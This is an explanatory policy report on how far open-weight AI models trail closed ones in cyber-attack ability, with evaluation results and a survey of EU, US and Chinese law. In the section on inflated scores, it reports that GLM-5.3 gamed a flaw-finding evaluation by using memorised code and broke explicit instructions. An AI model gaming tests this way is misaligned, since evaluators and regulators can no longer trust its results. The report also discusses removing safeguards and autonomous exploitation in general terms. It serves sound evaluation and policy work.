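Once a developer has published a model's weights, the people at risk have to protect themselves, mostly by fixing their software. They have more time to do this if the dangerous ability appeared first in a closed model, because they can use that model to find and repair flaws before anyone can download one with the same ability and no safeguards. This extra time is roughly equal to the lag between closed and open-weight models.

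In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it describes as the first able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Defenders had between four and five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Anthropic considers that model similarly capable of building complete attacks.

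That window is short for many organisations, because someone has to repair each flaw a model finds and users then have to install the update. In June, leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that political infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

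### The British measurements

In July 2026, Britain's AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber abilities. The estimate used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as analysing a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 require a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight are meant for people with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task.

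AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
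| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Slightly older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which beat it | At least 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4 Pro, but the strongest open-weight model determines how soon dangerous cyber abilities become openly available. CAISI reached a similar result with different tests. It judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old, although it put GLM-5.2's overall lag at six months.

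The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one run of Opus 4.5 cost as much as about 70 runs of V4 Pro. Extra runs partly make up for a low success rate, but they help little if the model gets stuck at the same point every time.

### Why the lag is longer for whole attacks

Small differences in reliability matter more in a long attack. If a model completes each step 95% of the time and cannot retry, it will finish all 32 steps in about 19% of runs. At 99% reliability, that rises to about 72%. This explains why scores can differ much more on the network than on narrow tasks, but not why the lag in months is longer. If GLM-5.2 had the same mix of skills as Opus 4.6, the two would have matched on both tests. GLM-5.2 must have been relatively weak at something the network required.

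Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, based on the security company's own tests, attributes the remaining gap less to basic knowledge than to reliability and efficiency over long operations, in which a model has to recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a result. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has a related suspicion that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well than closed ones.

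AISI is more cautious because it cannot tell from its results whether a model lost track of a long plan or lacked the skill for a particular step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which might mean that one obstacle stopped it. TechInformed notes that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 11 does not mean finishing a third of the work.

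The difference between four and seven months may also be less precise than it looks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, so an open-weight model that fell slightly short of Opus 4.6 could be measured as seven months behind instead of four. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence.

A test from November suggests that open-weight models do much better when other software handles the planning. The Israeli company A Security built new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so no model could have seen them in training. It ran every model inside its own four-agent system and gave each the same 100 leads to investigate. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability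 Discovery New Test*. Four other closed models did worse. DeepSeek's lead was only one flaw out of 14, and A Security tested no Anthropic models. But the result fits the idea that open-weight models are closest to the frontier on short, well-defined jobs.

### Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published the model's weights. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards credit for each stage the model reaches towards a full exploit, which gives an attacker control. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the score for the leading American models.

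| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with a full exploit, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading closed models. However, K3 completed the whole attack on the network in one of its ten runs, which its average does not show. The best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. With so few runs, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If that rate is 10%, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

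Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker. The attacker also started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it was inside.

About a month after K3 was found to produce no full exploits, another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, produced them on the same benchmark. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). That difference could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so independent results matter. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor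 at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). CAISI also rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September.

GLM-5.3 was still far behind leading closed models on longer attacks. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular found it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored zero on this benchmark.

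### Epoch AI's estimate and the missing tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in cyber abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for hacking. The Cyber ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*

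This estimate puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of closed models from early 2026, whereas Anthropic's ExploitBench results put it close to a model from April. A model can catch up on one benchmark before it catches up on an average of fifteen. It is unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's cyber lag is longer than its general lag of four months, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the October figures are not evidence that the lag has grown since July.

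Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened the lag behind closed models again, but the evidence comes from its developer, Moonshot. Estimating the lag in months from the model's large gain on the company's internal test would require results from leading closed models under the same conditions. Outside testers had not published a comparable cyber evaluation by early December, a month after the weights became public.

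### When a score is too high

Z.ai announced in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. There is reason to be careful with such scores. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws in open-source code, the model used code it had reconstructed from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that the model broke explicit instructions in a separate evaluation.

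These were not CyberGym runs, so they don't show how much Z.ai's score was inflated. Memorised code can also help an attacker whose target runs that code. But a model that relies on memorised code may do much worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen.

An inflated score can lead a government to restrict a model that defenders need. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models had stopped them from helping. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a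 hospital can change its defences. Both points can be true, and governments still need to know what the model can really do.

An inflated score can also weaken the case for caution. If people believe that a downloadable model already matches the best closed one, a closed developer has little reason to restrict its own model. If Anthropic had believed this in April because of an inflated score and released Mythos Preview to everyone, attackers would have had access at the same time as defenders, who would have lost their preparation window.

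### When a score is too low

A test can miss a dangerous ability if it ends too early. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six recent versions of Firefox in an isolated environment. It succeeded against all six, but its fastest attempt took 12 hours, so a test with a ten-hour limit would have recorded no successes.

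How testers elicit a model's abilities matters for the same reason. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not look for the prompts, tools or settings that suited them best. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, although a malicious user could remove them. The results are still useful, but they measure how the models performed under particular conditions, which an attacker can change.

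Further training can add much more. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie attributes GLM-5.3's gains to post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The weights that CAISI tested in July could therefore support considerably more hacking ability than they showed, so a low score for a set of weights is not a permanent limit. However, few groups have Z.ai's data, staff and computing power, so not every criminal could have made the same improvement.

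Testers can reduce the problem by reporting how results change as a model uses more tokens. AISI plots the number of steps a model completes on AISI's simulated network against the number of tokens used. If the line is still rising at the token limit, the final score is probably too low. If it has been flat for a long time, more tokens are unlikely to help, though better tools might.

A developer that overestimates a model's danger can still publish it later, after users have lost some time and money, but one that underestimates the danger cannot take back the published weights. If releasing a dangerous model would cause 50 times as much harm as a month's delay, the delay is worthwhile when there is more than a 2% chance that the extra tests will reveal the danger and stop the release. Nobody knows the real ratio, and a developer could abuse this argument to delay indefinitely, but even a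 small chance of a serious underestimate can justify more testing.

### Absolute thresholds

The lag between closed and open-weight models helps predict when an ability will spread, but not whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a certain attack requires a model that scores at least 100. If the best closed model scores 90 and the best open-weight model scores 89, neither can carry out the attack, even though open-weight models have almost caught up. If the scores later rise to 160 and 110, the gap is much larger, but anyone can download a model that can carry out the attack.

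GLM-5.3 seems to have passed such a threshold for Firefox while it was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. Ament and colleagues found that it could attack Firefox using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing. Although stronger closed models existed and Mozilla was among the defenders that had made the most use of the preparation window, all six versions were still vulnerable.

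The same model failed against Chrome in similar tests that also cost about $100,000. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers had already used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build a working exploit from publicly known Chrome flaws, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in model costs. A useful threshold therefore has to specify the target, the budget, the amount of human help and whether the flaws are already known.

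Once a model passes the threshold, defense depends on how quickly each fix reaches users. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then get them to users faster. They also reported a previously unknown flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27.

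Moonshot aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability, but this limit is relative and loosens as other models improve. A fixed limit would rule out releasing a model that could, for example, cheaply compromise an up-to-date browser, even if the best closed model could already do so.

### Biology

There is much less public evidence about biological misuse than about cyber misuse, and AISI says its cyber results cannot be extended to other abilities. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the answers were right. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss measured biological ability, but that model was released in August 2025 and is much weaker than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

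The biology lag could be longer or shorter than the cyber lag. A computer can check within minutes whether an exploit works, so developers can train models on thousands of attempts. Laboratory work is slow and requires materials and practical skill. But open-weight models are already close to closed ones on some tests of scientific knowledge. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Written tests hardly measure practical skill, so these scores do not show how much either model would help a novice in a laboratory.

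## How the law treats open-weight models

The European Union regulates the developers of general-purpose models and treats some open releases more lightly than others. The United States has a voluntary testing scheme that exempts American open-weight models. China encourages open release but is drafting conditions for it. None of the three can recall a copy already on a private machine, so their rules apply mainly to developers before release and to businesses that host or use the model afterwards.

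### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Uploading the weights to a public site where Europeans can download them counts as putting the model on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, sets out the basic duties and the exception for open-source models. Its *General FAQ* covers the duty to appoint a representative and the extra duties for models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those powerful or widespread enough to do serious harm across the EU).

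| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
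| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Open-source developers still have to publish a summary of their training content because releasing the weights does not disclose that content. The summary is unlikely to settle arguments about contamination, since outsiders cannot search it for test questions.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A licence does not meet this requirement if large users need a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence has such a condition for big hosting companies, and Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot avoids calling the model open source. DeepSeek released V4 Pro under the MIT licence,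 which has no such condition, so the model should qualify unless it poses systemic risk.

### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The Act puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing but has equivalent capabilities or impact. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, lists factors to consider, including the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex on designation also lists benchmarks.

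A developer whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the guidelines invite it to submit benchmark results as evidence. This gives the developer a reason to emphasise its model's weaknesses. Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would help its case, though its long list of wins over closed models would not. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the class, which is sensible for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

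The standard is relative and, according to the guidelines, is expected to rise as the best models improve. A model six months behind the frontier might therefore fall below the standard even if it had dangerous capabilities that no model had when the Act became law.

Some of the extra duties also fit open-weight models badly. A developer can test its model before publishing the weights, but it has no reliable way to learn about incidents on other people's machines. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

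### Which open-weight models pass the threshold

Epoch AI's estimates show how loosely training compute now tracks capability. The last column gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Weights | Estimated training compute | Above 10²⁵? | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 142.0 |
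| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Yes | 150.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 20 points higher. Kimi K2.5 used perhaps a tenth as much compute as GPT-5 and came within two points of its score, well inside the error range.

For newer models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The large open-weight models activate only a small part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the model of that name, lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, for an estimated total of about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

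Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. At that size, training passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, barely more than K2 used. Epoch AI's figure for K2.5 implies about 30 trillion tokens, and if K3 trained on as many, it used about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. K3 is therefore very probably above the threshold. K3.1 Pro very probably is too, because the Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle.

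DeepSeek V4 Pro is a closer case. It has 49 billion active parameters, according to The Decoder, and SemiAnalysis lists more than 32 trillion training tokens. Those figures imply at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 6% below the threshold. The Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so V4 Pro could be on either side. If it is over the threshold, DeepSeek would owe every duty in the first table rather than only a copyright policy and a training summary.

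The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters. If DeepSeek trained it on as many tokens as the larger model, it used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the threshold. Its successor, V4.1-Flash, found more of the planted flaws than any other model in A Security's November test. This suggests that a small training run can produce a model with useful hacking skills, though the successor may have used more compute than V4-Flash.

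### Rules based on compute and rules based on scores

Compute is useful to a regulator because a developer can predict it before training starts, and nobody can change it afterwards by choosing a different prompt or harness. But outsiders often have to rely on the developer's figure. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that level. When it had to infer compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

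A fixed compute threshold also becomes less meaningful as training methods improve. Moonshot reports that K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so 10²⁵ operations now achieve roughly what 2.5 × 10²⁵ did a generation earlier. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, but it might have to raise it to cover only the most advanced models. Distillation adds another problem, because the recital counts the compute a developer spends generating synthetic data but does not mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher model.

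A rule based on scores measures something closer to the danger, but it has all the problems of benchmarks. Contamination could bring a fairly harmless model under the rule, and a test that ends too early could leave out a dangerous one. Developers want high scores on a leaderboard, but if a high score brings legal duties, they may prefer to test with little effort or a poor harness. A regulator therefore can't rely on scores that developers report.

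A better rule would probably use compute to decide which models to examine, and private tests on modified copies to decide what the developer must do. It would also need a way to examine small models that perform unusually well. The AI Act allows for this, since the Commission can change the threshold, add benchmarks and designate individual models.

### Enforcing the EU rules abroad

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

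On August 29 the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Receiving a request does not mean that a company broke the law.

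Enforcement may be difficult. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began. A fine is a serious threat to a company with European customers, but less so to one that only publishes weights and earns its money elsewhere. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but this would not delete the copies people already have.

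### The United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4 the White House showed AI companies a framework for this testing, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The framework asks developers to voluntarily submit closed American models that reach state-of-the-art results on cybersecurity benchmarks. Both Xinhua and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that American open-weight models are exempt. Xinhua's sources said the government might still review exempt models later if their abilities improved sharply.

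This exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw. It does little harm while American open-weight models remain far behind the frontier, since the benchmark condition would already leave out weak models. It makes a difference only when one of them becomes powerful enough to need testing.

The framework does not cover Chinese models. CAISI evaluates some of them, occasionally before release, as with Kimi K3, but its reports are not binding. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases and technical defences against distillation.

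The administration has also considered making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Two House committee chairmen have opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The policy analyst Dean Ball expected something like this. He argued that officials could discourage such use at regulated companies by warning of possible backdoors, without banning anything, The Decoder reports.

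California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report critical incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the estimate above, Kimi K3 would reach California's threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens.

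### China

Nearly all the leading open-weight developers are in China. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, they publish weights partly because American limits on chip exports leave them without the hardware to serve their models widely, and publishing lets other firms host them.

China's official policy on open models is mixed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, but the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems. It also reports that the national standards body is drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers who commit to EU rules might also face limits on sending the most advanced weights abroad.

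Any Chinese limit on releasing open weights would affect future models more than existing ones. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 builds on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion builds on Qwen. China could stop the release of successors to DeepSeek V3 and Qwen, but it could not take back the weights already released.

### Who is bound after a release

| Measure | Foreign developer | Company that hosts or uses the model | Person with a private copy |
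|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for model developers | Yes, if it supplies the EU | Usually not | Only after very extensive retraining |
| EU rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes | Yes, if it offers such a service | Yes, if it offers such a service | Generally not |
| US testing before release | No | No | No |
| US disclosure proposal | No | Yes, for American companies that use Chinese models | No |

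Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less. Retraining K3 on 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Even if K3's training compute only just met the EU threshold, that would be less than a ten-thousandth of the amount that triggers the duties. Criminal law still applies to what the person does with the model.

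Hosts are easier to regulate than people with private copies, and most users of the largest models depend on hosts. A government could require hosts to run filters and check their customers, though determined users could still go elsewhere.

### Policy positions and the measurements behind them

Supporters of open release by default want governments to let developers publish models unless there is strong evidence of harm. In July, 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Their best argument outside the United States is independence. After Washington's June order took Fable 5 offline, Emmanuel Macron warned American leaders about the damage they could do by switching off access overnight. A company with its own copy of a model doesn't face that risk and may also save money. Huxiu reports that the company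 Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4.

The case for open release depends on marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Measuring it requires a worst-case comparison like the one OpenAI attempted for gpt-oss, but with equal effort spent on the rival models. There also needs to be an absolute limit on risk.

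Others want independent testing before any powerful model is released. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator, according to Clark. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release, and the law could later require them to do so. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories legal protection to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

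The argument for testing before release is strongest for open weights, because a developer that finds a problem can still keep the weights private. But the tests have to cover modified versions of the model, so a month of prompting on a hosted service would not be enough.

A stricter policy would delay or forbid the release of models above a certain level of danger. Its supporters mainly argue that nobody can undo a mistaken release. The policy needs an absolute measure of danger, such as whether a model can attack an up-to-date browser for less than a stated sum. It also needs cooperation between countries. An American ban on publishing such models would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3, and might have left American defenders with fewer models of their own to run.

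Governments can invest in defence regardless of what foreign developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai publish. They can pay for software repairs, give defenders early access to closed models and help hospitals install updates. The important measurements are how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in a particular dangerous skill and how long defenders need to prepare. If open-weight models gain the skill five months after closed ones and hospitals take eight months to install the necessary fixes, the hospitals will be exposed for three months. Biology is harder because governments cannot distribute a new vaccine as quickly as a browser update, and nobody has a good public estimate of how much time they would have to prepare.
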